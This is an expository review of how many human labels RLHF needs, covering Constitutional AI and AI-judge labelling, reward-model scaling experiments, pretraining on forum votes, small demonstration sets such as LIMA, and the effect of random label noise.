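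The evidence that pretrained models are taking over human work is somewhat clearer for demonstrations. Meta's team set aside millions of demonstrations from outside sources, got better results from several thousand careful ones, and stopped collecting at 27,540. When they compared 180 human-written answers with the model's, the model's were often just as good. They concluded that people's time was better spent comparing answers than writing them. So a stronger model reduced the demand for human demonstrations while the demand for preference labels kept growing. Only controlled experiments, such as Stiennon and colleagues' scaling measurements, can show whether a stronger model also reduces the number of preference labels needed for a given result.

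### From a written principle to a reward model

Developers can also reduce human labelling by having a model judge answers, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In Constitutional AI, people write principles, and a model applies them to individual answers. Bai and colleagues trained their model in two stages and wrote a separate set of 16 principles about harmlessness for each stage.

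The first stage produces examples for a model to imitate. The researchers took a model trained with human labels to be helpful, but not harmless, and gave it requests such as help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommended an app. When prompted to criticise its answer under one of the principles, it wrote that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy. When prompted again, it rewrote the answer to advise against the idea. The model revised its answer to each request up to four times, and the researchers then trained a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

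The second stage produces preference labels. The newly trained model writes two answers to a request. The researchers put the request and both answers into a multiple-choice question for another model, along with a few worked examples and one principle drawn at random from the second set. One such principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers take the probabilities that the judging model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token and rescale them to add up to 100%. If the probabilities are 6% and 2%, the label becomes 75% for A and 25% for B.

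A reward model then trains on these fractional labels. If p is its own predicted probability that A is better, its loss on this pair is

loss = −0.75 log p − 0.25 log(1 − p)

With a label of 0.75 for A, the loss is lowest when the reward model also gives A a probability of 0.75, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means scoring A higher by log 3, or about 1.1 points. Training on an all-or-nothing label for A would keep pushing the two scores apart, however close the choice was. Bai and colleagues got much better results with fractional labels, probably because the judging model's probabilities roughly matched how often it was right. Once the reward model is trained, the rest is ordinary RLHF.

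In a second version, the judging model reasoned in writing before it chose. This made its judgments more accurate, but after arguing for one answer, it gave that answer a probability close to 100%. The policy then learned to give extreme responses. Restricting every label to between 40% and 60% fixed this by limiting the target score gap between two answers to log 1.5, about 0.4 points.

Model judges are also sensitive to how they are asked to compare answers. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) found in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that the order of the answers influenced the model's choice, especially with smaller models, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that comparing a model's separate scores for each answer matched people's preferences more often than asking it to choose between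 the two directly.

Principles are much easier to change than labels. When Bai and colleagues trained too long against their reward model, the policy became preachy and added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. With human labels, the same change could have required new instructions for the judges and a new round of comparisons.

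### How people judged the results

Crowdworkers found the Constitutional AI models more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels, at a given level of helpfulness. However, the test conditions favoured the AI labels. In the earlier project, crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive answers, so the models trained on their labels learned to dodge sensitive questions. For the new tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer answers that engaged with the question and explained any objection. The human-trained models were therefore judged by a standard that had not been used to label their training data, while the researchers could write the principles using what they had learned since. Part of the Constitutional AI models' advantage came from clearer instructions, which human labellers could also have followed.

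In a more controlled comparison, Lee and colleagues took existing sets of human preference labels, had a version of Google's PaLM 2 model label the same pairs, and trained one policy on the human labels and another on the AI labels. For summaries, human raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When raters compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for dialogue, so neither had a measurable advantage. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

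Judges rated 88% of answers from the policy trained on AI labels harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. The human labels, from Anthropic's first assistant project, were unusually weak. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. They had also asked the crowdworkers to pick the more harmful answer at each turn, which they later judged a poor way to teach good behaviour. The 12-point lead is therefore good evidence that AI labels work better than these human labels, but weaker evidence that they work better than human labels in general.

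The judging model in the main experiment was also much larger than the policy it trained, so some of the benefit may have come from passing a large model's knowledge to a small one. When Lee and colleagues used a judge of the same size as the policy, people still preferred the result to the starting model 68% of the time on summaries. They also tried replacing the reward model with direct scores from the judge, which rated each answer from 1 to 10 during training. For helpful dialogue, they used the same model as judge and starting policy, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time. The model could evidently recognise better answers than it usually wrote, as expected from the elicitation argument. Combining human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone, although the researchers tried only a few ways of combining them.

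AI labels looked less interchangeable with human ones in a more recent test. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four model judges and three people compared the same 150 pairs of answers, one from a model before reinforcement learning and one from after it. The majority of the model judges preferred the later answer in 63.3% of pairs, compared with 50.7% for the majority of the people. The people were not experts, and individually they preferred the later answer in 45.3% to 54.7% of pairs, so their mistakes may explain some of the gap. A taste shared by the four models could also explain it, in which case a developer who relied on model judges would have overestimated how much the training helped.

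The same difficulty affects claims that training needs hardly any human labels. *ALMA* (2024) reports that a pretrained Llama 3 model came close to Meta's own chat version with fewer than 10,000 labelled examples, less than 1% of the usual amount of human annotation. Starting from those examples, the model trained for 11 rounds on data it generated itself. But another language model and a reward model scored the results, so we don't know whether people would find the two models about equally good.

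*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a series of reward models trained on preference data that people and models curated together. Because most reward-model benchmarks now rely on synthetic or automatic labels, the paper also tests its models against human judgments on a private set of comparisons. The model with 1.7 billion parameters matched human judgments 71.0% of the time, the one with 4 billion 75.6%, and the one with 8 billion 81.2%. The trend suggests that a stronger pretrained model learns more from the same curated data. However, the largest model was built on Llama and the other two on Qwen, so size may not account for the whole difference.

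### The human labels inside AI labels

A model can label data without taking up human time, but it may have been trained on labels that people made earlier. For its 340-billion-parameter model, for example, NVIDIA used 10,000 human-labeled items from HelpSteer2 to train a reward model, which then ranked most of the answers in two preference sets of 160,000 and 300,000 pairs. Human judges later compared the finished model with a version of GPT-4 and found it better 28% of the time, equal 47% of the time and worse 25% of the time.

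Those 10,000 labels still made a large difference. NVIDIA had first asked a language model which of two answers was better. On the hardest category of a standard benchmark, where the two answers are difficult to tell apart, this method was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The reward model trained on human ratings was right 87% of the time. Its AI labels therefore copied human judgment and extended it to new prompts, but any bias the model had learned from its 10,000 examples would also affect all the pairs it ranked.

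The figure of 20,000 human-annotated items also understates how much the model depended on human data. NVIDIA generated its first synthetic conversations with Mixtral, which another company had already trained to follow instructions, and the count leaves out any human data used to train Mixtral. It also does not seem to include the human-annotated question-answering data that NVIDIA lists among its additional sources. The first version trained on Mixtral's output was still better than Mixtral, and NVIDIA used it to write better data for the next version. The company credits part of the improvement to its stronger pretrained model.

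Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 models as judges, which had been trained on instructions but not with reinforcement learning. The judges' labels replaced human labels in training, but the researchers still used human labels to choose the judges' prompts. For each task, they tried several prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 human comparisons and used the one whose results agreed best with people's choices.

Constitutional AI comes closer to doing without human labels. In its main version, a plain pretrained model judged harmlessness, guided only by 16 principles and a few worked examples. This strongly supports the idea that pretraining had already supplied a usable concept of harm, because a sentence or two cannot teach the concept to a model that lacks it. Bai and colleagues note how few bits of information the principles contain. People still provided 135,296 helpfulness comparisons and wrote 42,496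 of the provocative requests used in training. The researchers also needed more than 18,000 new human comparisons to test their models, almost as many items as NVIDIA later used for its whole alignment process. In the version with written reasoning, the judge was a model that had been trained on human helpfulness labels.

Even 16 principles may be more than necessary. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) replaced them with a general principle about what is good for humanity. A model trained on this principle and the usual human helpfulness labels was nearly as harmless as the Constitutional AI model, although none of its labels dealt specifically with harmlessness. With a broad principle, the judging model has to fill in more of the details from what it learned in pretraining.

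People also have to choose the principles. Bai and colleagues picked theirs informally for research purposes and wrote that a wider group should develop them in future. *C3AI* (2025) describes one way to do this. Its collection of principles includes items from psychological surveys of human values and the 20 most widely agreed statements from a project that asked a representative sample of Americans how an AI should behave. A few statements chosen this way can draw on the views of more people than a typical labelling team includes. But people who agree on a general statement such as "be respectful" may still disagree about which of two answers is more respectful, and a model applying the principle makes that choice without public input.

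Human comparisons can also help to write the grading rules. A model learned from the comparisons made by the 16 readers of research reports to write a separate grading scheme for each question. A model can then apply such schemes to any number of new reports. This again reuses the human labels, but people can read and correct a written list of criteria much more easily than a reward model's scores.

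Developers can label some preference pairs without a judge, human or AI. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta made such pairs to train the version of Llama 3 that interprets images. A language model introduced small errors into good answers, such as a wrong object or a miscalculation, and the altered answers served as the rejected ones. The original is better by construction, so the label is almost certain to be right, but the pairs cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to introduce. Meta used them alongside human comparisons of answers from its best recent models. Meta also let the human judges correct the answer they had chosen, because even the better of two descriptions of an image can contain a mistake.

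Lambert describes a similar shift across the industry, with many new teams skipping human preference data and using AI labels or ready-made reward models instead. Besides comparing answers, people increasingly write training prompts and work on problems at the limit of what current models can do. Counts of preference labels don't include this work.

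## How much do more labels help, and does a larger model need fewer?

Unlike published label counts, controlled experiments can show how much a model learns from each label. Researchers train reward models of several sizes on the same task, vary the number of labels, and measure how often each model correctly predicts judgments that were not in its training data. In most of these experiments, the benefit of each additional label shrinks quickly. Larger models are usually more accurate with the same labels, but few experiments measure how many fewer labels a larger model needs to reach the same accuracy as a smaller one.

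### Two ways to read a learning curve

Suppose that after 1,000 labels, a small reward model is right 60% of the time and a larger one is right 64% of the time, and that both gain 2 percentage points whenever the number of labels doubles. The larger model is then 4 points more accurate with the same number of labels, and it needs a quarter as many labels to reach the same accuracy. For example, it reaches 66% with 2,000 labels, while the small model needs 8,000.

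In this example, each doubling of the labels improves both models equally, so the whole saving comes from the larger model's higher starting accuracy. If the larger model also gained more from each doubling, the saving would grow as the target rose. If the small model levelled off at 65%, no number of labels would get it to 66%.

An experiment that compares model sizes at a single label count measures the gap in accuracy, but not how many labels the larger model saves, which also depends on how quickly accuracy rises with more labels. If each doubling of the label count adds only 1 point of accuracy, the smaller model would need 32 times as many labels to close a 5-point gap.

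### What doubling the labels buys

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the number of labels raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If both trends held throughout these ranges, a model twice as large would match the smaller one's accuracy with about a third of the labels.

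That estimate relies on average slopes from one narrow task, and the largest set of labels was only eight times the smallest. The curves must also flatten eventually, because judges disagree with each other. On summaries of news articles, which the reward models were not trained on, the 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with the judges 66.5% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. Beyond that level of agreement, neither a larger model nor more labels can improve the measured accuracy much.

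A reward model may also learn almost nothing from a small number of labels. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, so the small models were limited by too little data rather than too few training steps.

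Above 2,000 comparisons, the larger reward models generally improved faster as labels were added, but they did not pass the threshold much earlier. This counts somewhat against the elicitation argument, because a larger model should have needed fewer labels to find the right concept if pretraining had already supplied it. Gao and colleagues warn that other results inside OpenAI contradicted the threshold result, so it may be specific to their setup. Their reward models also had at most 3 billion parameters.

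With the reward model's size fixed at 12 million parameters, training on more labelled comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on new comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, even if one had reached that loss through size and the other through more data, and they found weak evidence for this. If they are right, a developer can replace some labels with a larger reward model without making overoptimisation worse.

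### Prompts without new labels

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, concluded that RLHF benefits less from additional resources than pretraining does. The weak returns came mainly from adding prompts to train the policy, which requires no new labels. The researchers collected more than 200,000 such prompts. The policy's reward rose steadily throughout training, but its results on maths and coding tests improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance was worse when training used 20% or 50% of a newly collected prompt set than when it used 10%.

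Adding data for the reward model worked better. Hou and colleagues took 11,000 maths questions and varied both the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. More of either helped, and the improvement continued up to the full set. For the same total number of solutions, having more questions was better than having more solutions per question. These labels recorded whether a solution was correct, not which answer a person preferred, so adding human judgments of style or tact may help less.

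Hou and colleagues also compared reward models with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters trained on the same data. In one pair of runs, the policy's average score on five tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 50.7 to 52.3 with the smaller reward model and to 53.5 with the larger. On a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model worked better, and the researchers suggest that the larger one had fitted noise in the preference labels. The larger model therefore got more from the same data where answers had a definite standard, but the researchers did not vary the amount of data at each size, so the comparison does not show how many labels a larger model could save.

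Increasing the size of the policy, rather than the reward model, reduced the gain from training. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. A stronger policy may start closer to what labelers prefer and have less to gain. Or the reward model may be too weak to tell a strong policy's good answers from its best ones, in which case the developer needs better judgments. Gao and colleagues also found that a larger policy gained less, but it did not exploit the reward model more than the smaller one did, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance. They tested only two policy sizes, the larger with 6 billion parameters.

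### Choosing among random rewards

Gao and colleagues found smooth formulas for the effect of reward-model size, but the effect of the number of labels was less regular. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a formula for the effect of the number of labels by treating training as a choice among answers of unknown quality.

In their model, each possible answer has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p, so p reflects how useful labels collected for one prompt are for another. The starting policy chooses among suitable answers without knowing their rewards and earns μ on average. Then judges make M comparisons, and a trained policy uses the results to choose better answers, while staying within a KL distance K of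 the starting policy. Its gain is its average reward minus μ. Aouad and colleagues prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof derives one limit from the number of labels and another from the KL distance. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The labels give no information about the other answers, so choosing one of those earns only μ on average. Let Z be the amount by which the best compared answer that suits the prompt exceeds μ, or zero if no such answer does. The gain cannot exceed the average of Z.

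On average, at most 2pM compared answers suit the prompt. For any positive number t, e^(tZ) is no larger than 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over those answers, where R is an answer's reward, because either Z is zero or one term in the sum equals e^(tZ). For a normal distribution, the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is e^(t²σ²/2). It follows that

average of e^(tZ) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2)

The exponential function curves upwards, so e raised to t times the average of Z cannot exceed the left-hand side (this is Jensen's inequality). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

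average of Z ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest when its two terms are equal, which gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The limit from KL distance follows from a standard inequality in information theory. If a policy moves a distance K from its starting point, then for any t > 0 its average of t(R − μ) is at most K plus the logarithm of the starting policy's average of e^(t(R − μ)). The starting policy chose without knowing the rewards, so the latter average is at most e^(t²σ²/2). Dividing by t gives a gain of at most K/t + tσ²/2, and the best choice of t reduces this to σ√(2K). Both limits apply, so the gain is at most the smaller one.

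For large M and a fixed p, a policy can come within a factor of about √2 of this upper limit by choosing the best of about √(2M) answers, which the judges rank by comparing every pair. With 10,000 comparisons, they can rank 141 answers.

According to this model, more labels are useless if the policy has to stay very close to its starting point, and moving further is useless without more labels. The appropriate distance grows with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many labels justify an increase of about 2.3 in K. When labels are the limiting factor, the gain grows roughly in proportion to √(ln M):

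| Comparisons (M) | √(ln M) | Increase from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.63 | |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 0.32 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises this leading term by about 12%. The percentage is higher if labels transfer poorly between prompts. With p = 0.01, the same tenfold increase raises √(ln(pM)) by about 22%.

### Testing the law with 300,000 comparisons

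Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a large reward model (70 billion parameters) in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had done for theirs. For each of 1,000 prompts that users had sent to chatbots, they generated 600 answers with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and grouped them into 300 pairs. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs.

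To measure the gain, the researchers generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Each trained reward model picked the best of N answers, for N up to 8,192, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored the choice. The researchers recorded the highest average gain at any N. A developer without access to the true scores would not know which N was best, so these figures show the most a developer could gain from the labels.

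They then fitted the curve a + b√(ln M), where a and b are constants. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line. The √(ln M) curve also fitted well for the larger reward models, for another optimisation method and for runs with noisy labels.

A curve based on ln M, without the square root, fit almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation for the smallest model. The square root's advantage was slightly clearer for the larger models. With ln M, every tenfold increase in labels adds the same amount, and with the square root, each adds a little less than the one before. The choice of curve matters for predicting the value of a hundred million labels, but both imply that a developer has to multiply the number of labels, rather than add a fixed number, to keep improving at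 a similar rate.

The constant a also makes the 12% figure less precise. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons adds 0.36b to the fitted gain, but the percentage increase depends on a. Every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The improvement may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of labels, which would match Hou and colleagues' results on maths questions.

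The formula fits well at three model sizes, but this does not show that larger models need fewer labels. Aouad and colleagues fitted a and b separately for each size, and their statistical tests compare different formulas at the same size. Two curves can have the same shape but different heights, and because the curve is so flat, even a slightly higher one would mean that far fewer labels are needed. A model whose curve was higher by 0.36b would achieve with 10,000 comparisons what the other achieved with 100,000.

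The proof also doesn't set a minimum number of labels for a pretrained model. It applies to any method of learning from comparisons, but it assumes that the learner has no information about an answer until a judge compares it. According to the elicitation argument, a pretrained model already contains good information about which answers are better, and one comparison can inform its predictions about thousands of others. The reward models in the experiment were pretrained and generalised to new prompts, so the proof only partly explains the close fit observed in the experiment. The true rewards were also not exactly normally distributed. For four prompts that the researchers examined, the distributions were all skewed towards low scores.

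The theory also assumes that the pairs are chosen without any information about their rewards, so it does not cover methods that pick the most informative comparisons during training. These methods can reduce the number of labels needed about tenfold.

### Learning from forum votes first

A developer can give a reward model a head start by training it on free judgments before paid labels. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called this preference model pretraining in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They first trained models on millions of pairs from public websites, including Stack Exchange answers and Reddit comments with different numbers of votes, and Wikipedia pages before and after editors removed vandalism. They then fine-tuned the models on small sets of examples from seven tasks, including choosing the better of two summaries, finding the most sensible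 continuation of a story, and judging whether actions are morally acceptable.

With only 500 pairs for fine-tuning, the extra pretraining clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters, but smaller models did not seem to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, the larger models still benefited, but less, as we would expect if pretraining and labels supply some of the same information. These results support the idea that larger models can learn a new judgment from few labels by using general knowledge of what people like.

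Pretraining on the forum data helped more when Askell and colleagues replaced the rankings with "good" and "bad" tags. For each pair of answers, the model had to predict which tag the better answer deserved and, separately, which tag the worse one deserved. With 500 pairs for fine-tuning, this improved accuracy by about 5% compared with pretraining on the rankings themselves. They think a model trained on rankings learns one website's scale of quality and then has to unlearn it when the next task uses a different scale.

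### Which judgments improve with scale

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and to models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The effect of scale differed across the three kinds of judgment they tested.

Models of every size improved steadily at spotting flawed answers, such as polished answers with a factual error or answers to a different question. On tests with a correct answer, such as maths and coding, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any test, however many pairs it trained on. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on some and got worse on others, and the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them. It makes little sense to ask how many labels a larger model saves on these tests, because more labels of this kind would not have helped the smallest model catch up.

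For subjective judgments of which answer is better overall, more forum data brought no lasting improvement at any model size, and the 72-billion-parameter model was not noticeably better than the 7-billion-parameter one. This is partly because the models relied less on length and formatting as training continued, while many of the people and AI judges whose judgments the tests rely on still favoured longer answers. After Wang and colleagues corrected for style, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three subjective tests, but more data still did not help.

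They also found a reason why learning from votes takes so many pairs. Stack Exchange users usually prefer the longer answer. Early in training, the model was right 82% of the time when the preferred answer was longer and only 57% of the time when it was shorter. With more training, accuracy stayed roughly constant when the preferred answer was longer, but rose with the logarithm of the number of pairs when it was shorter. The model quickly learned to favor longer answers, and most of its training went into learning the exceptions.

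The subject of the votes mattered surprisingly little. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model only on votes from the mathematics section of Stack Exchange. It correctly predicted people's general preferences between chatbot answers 62.9% of the time, compared with 62.8% for a model trained on the whole site. Votes on mathematics answers cannot have taught the model much about good travel advice, so this is some of the best evidence that preference training brings out a general concept of a good answer that the model already has.

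Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned reward models on three sets of preference pairs, with and without the forum training. The average scores on their eight tests with definite answers, corrected for style, were as follows:

| Preference pairs for fine-tuning | 7 billion parameters, no forum data | 7 billion, with forum data | 72 billion, no forum data | 72 billion, with forum data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
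| About 7,000 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| About 100,000 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
| About 800,000 | 72.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.0 |

At both sizes, a model with forum training and 7,000 pairs scored higher than one with 100,000 pairs and no forum training. The 72-billion-parameter model with 7,000 pairs and no forum training also beat the 7-billion-parameter model with 100,000. However, the three sets of pairs contain different material. Trained annotators carefully labelled the smallest, HelpSteer2, while GPT-4 supplied the judgments for the middle one, UltraFeedback. Good labels may explain part of the smallest set's advantage, so the more than tenfold difference in pairs may overstate how much model size or pretraining reduces the need for labels.

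With 800,000 pairs, the forum data improved the larger model by 0.9 points, down from 5.2. On a test of people's choices between chatbot answers, the same model gained 1.9 points from the forum data with 7,000 pairs and 0.8 with 800,000. Forum votes are also human judgments, so using them reduced the need for paid labels more than the need for human judgment.

### Pretraining a reward model without judgments

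Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, removed human judgment from this extra stage. Their method, POLAR, trains a reward model to recognise whether two texts came from the same language model. For each prompt, one language model writes two answers and another writes a third. The reward model is given the first answer as a reference and learns to score the second, which came from the same language model, above the third. A program can generate these examples without limit, and Dou and colleagues used 184 language models and checkpoints to produce 3.6 trillion tokens for their larger reward model.

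After this stage, the reward model can measure how similar two answers are in ways that distinguish one model from another, but it hasn't learned which differences people care about. To teach it this, Dou and colleagues used 150,000 examples in which people had ranked three answers. The best answer served as the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best above the worst. During later policy training, the reward model compares each new answer with a reference answer from a strong model such as GPT-4o.

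The human rankings were still necessary. On a test of human preferences, the 1.8-billion-parameter reward model was 66.3% accurate before training on the rankings and 74.0% accurate afterwards. A simple measure of how similar an answer's meaning was to the reference reached 65.5%, so pretraining alone added little on this test.

Dou and colleagues tested POLAR's pretraining by training policies with reward models that had learned from the same human rankings, with and without that pretraining. The starting policy averaged 56.5 on 20 tests. The 1.8-billion-parameter reward model raised the average to 62.6 with the pretraining and 59.5 without it. The 7-billion-parameter model raised it to 63.2 with the pretraining and 60.8 without it. The smaller reward model with the pretraining therefore did better than the larger one without it, which had almost four times as many parameters.

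These results show a higher score from the same labels. Dou and colleagues never varied the number of labels, so they did not measure a reduction in the number needed. They state that POLAR needs far fewer labels than other reward models, and list 40 million for one competitor, Skywork-Reward. But elsewhere in the paper they describe Skywork-Reward's training set as 80,000 preference pairs, fewer than POLAR's 150,000 examples. For another competitor, WorldPM, they count 15 million forum votes as labelled data, although nobody was paid to label them.

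Accuracy at predicting preferences may also understate the benefit of a larger reward model. POLAR's two reward models were similarly accurate, but training raised the average score of a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters from 47.4 to 52.7 with the smaller reward model and to 56.3 with the larger one.

### When a thousand demonstrations are enough

The best-known evidence that a small number of demonstrations is enough is *LIMA* (2023), by Zhou, Liu and colleagues. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 carefully selected prompts and answers, without any preference labels. Human judges found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples from 2,000 to 32,000 did not improve answer quality, as rated by another language model.

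Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues retested the role of careful selection in *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) by training models on the 1,000 longest answers from an existing dataset. Language-model judges preferred these models to ones trained on LIMA's examples. This supports the claim that 1,000 examples are enough for good chat answers, but it also suggests that much of what the examples teach is to write long answers, which such judges tend to reward.

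In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx tested specific skills instead of general chat quality. Performance on tasks such as maths and multi-step reasoning kept rising with the number of examples, following a power law. Mistakes in style and format disappeared early, while reasoning continued to improve. LIMA's plateau therefore seems to apply more to the style of an answer than to its content.

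Demonstrations also leave out information that preference labels contain. Askell and colleagues trained models on the same pairs of answers, either to imitate the better answer or to score it above the worse one. The two methods worked about equally well when answers were either right or wrong, such as code that passes or fails its tests. Learning from the comparison worked much better when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries, and its advantage tended to grow with model size.

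## How much random error in the labels can a capable model absorb?

Developers can make up for random errors in preference labels by collecting more labels, as long as fewer than half are wrong. The number they need grows slowly at first and then steeply as the error rate rises. They need about 1.6 times as many labels at an error rate of 10%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

### The price of a random flip

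Suppose a developer wants to know whether judges care about a particular quality, such as mentioning the missing shifts in the summary of the schedule post. Each label counts as +1 if it favours the summary with that quality and −1 if it favours the other one. Other qualities also influence the judges, so the average of the correct labels is only a small positive number, s. Now let each label flip with probability η, whatever the answers say. A share 1 − η of the labels keeps its sign and a share η reverses it, so the average falls to

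(1 − η)s − ηs = (1 − 2η)s

Each label is still either +1 or −1, so the labels scatter about as widely as before. The random error in the average of n labels is about 1/√n, which makes the signal (1 − 2η)s√n times as large as the noise. To get back to the ratio that clean labels would have given, the developer has to multiply n by

1 / (1 − 2η)²

Developers rarely know η, but they can measure how often two judges agree. If both judges err independently at the rate η, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

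A = (1 − η)² + η²

This rearranges to 2A − 1 = (1 − 2η)², so the multiplier is 1/(2A − 1). InstructGPT's judges agreed with each other 73% of the time, which implies that they had an error rate of about 16% and that training needed about 2.2 times as many labels as it would have with perfect judges.

| Labels flipped | Signal left | Labels needed | Agreement between two such judges |
|---|---|---|---|
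| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times | 82% |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times | 68% |
| 25% | 50% | 4 times | 63% |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times | 58% |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times | 52% |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times | 51% |

The calculation in bits gave a factor of about five for a 25% error rate because it assumed that each clean label fully answered a yes-or-no question. When each clean label is only weak evidence, which is more common, the factor is four.

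Published estimates collected in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) put the error rate of crowd workers on one benchmark at 19% to 37%. The multiplier is 2.6 at 19% and about 15 at 37%.

### Where real labels break the formula

Judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but the formula assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Suppose judges never err on half of the pairs and choose at random on the other half because those pairs are so close. Two judges then agree on 75% of all pairs. From that agreement rate, the formula gives an error rate of about 15% and implies that training needs twice as many labels. But the clear pairs need no extra labels, and no number of labels would reveal a preference on the close ones.

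The formula also treats every disagreement as a mistake. On a pair that splits people 55 to 45, two people picked at random agree only 50.5% of the time, so the multiplier is 100 even if nobody has made a mistake.

Shared mistakes distort the estimate in the opposite direction. Judges who all make the same mistakes agree perfectly, so the multiplier is 1. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives an idea of how much the assumption of independent errors matters. The experiment used DPO to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's preference labels. Flipping 40% of the labels at random lowered the model's accuracy at ranking answers from 63.3% to 57.0%. When the flips depended on the length of the answers, flipping only 10% lowered it to 51.7%.

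Simulated label errors may be a poor guide to real ones. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites a benchmark for finding names in text, on which real errors by experts, crowd workers and language models did considerably more damage than simulated ones.

### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs. One was DeBERTa, a text classifier with 86 million parameters, and the other was Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion. Wu measured the reward margin, the average score difference between the preferred and rejected answers, on 8,552 test pairs with their original labels. The margin fell by half when 16.3% of the training pairs were swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

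Random label flips can shrink a reward model's margin without changing which answer it ranks higher. If p is the probability that an unflipped label favours A, flipping a share η of the labels changes it to (1 − η)p + η(1 − p), which is still above 50% if p is and η is below 50%. Suppose A leads by 3 points, so that p is 95%. With 25% flips, only 73% of the labels favour A, and a reward model that fits them perfectly still ranks A higher, but by about 1 point, a third of the original margin. For very close pairs the margin halves at 25% flips, and for a 3-point lead it halves at about 15%. DeBERTa's result is close to 15%, so this arithmetic may explain it.

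Gemma lost its margin more slowly than the arithmetic predicts. Better pretraining may have helped it discount wrong labels, but the two models also differ in architecture and training settings. Both experiments started from imperfect data. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers implies an error rate of about 25% if both groups erred equally often. Swapping another 16.3% of labels at random would bring the total error rate to about 33%.

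DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With half of the labels swapped, it fell by 17.4 points and the model did no better than chance. The model had therefore lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing with 30% swapped.

As more labels were swapped, the scores also came to depend more on answer length. The correlation between length and score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% swapped. With 50% swapped, the reward model had learned nothing about quality but still tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score. The ordinary correlation fell back to 0.15 because the scores were so compressed.

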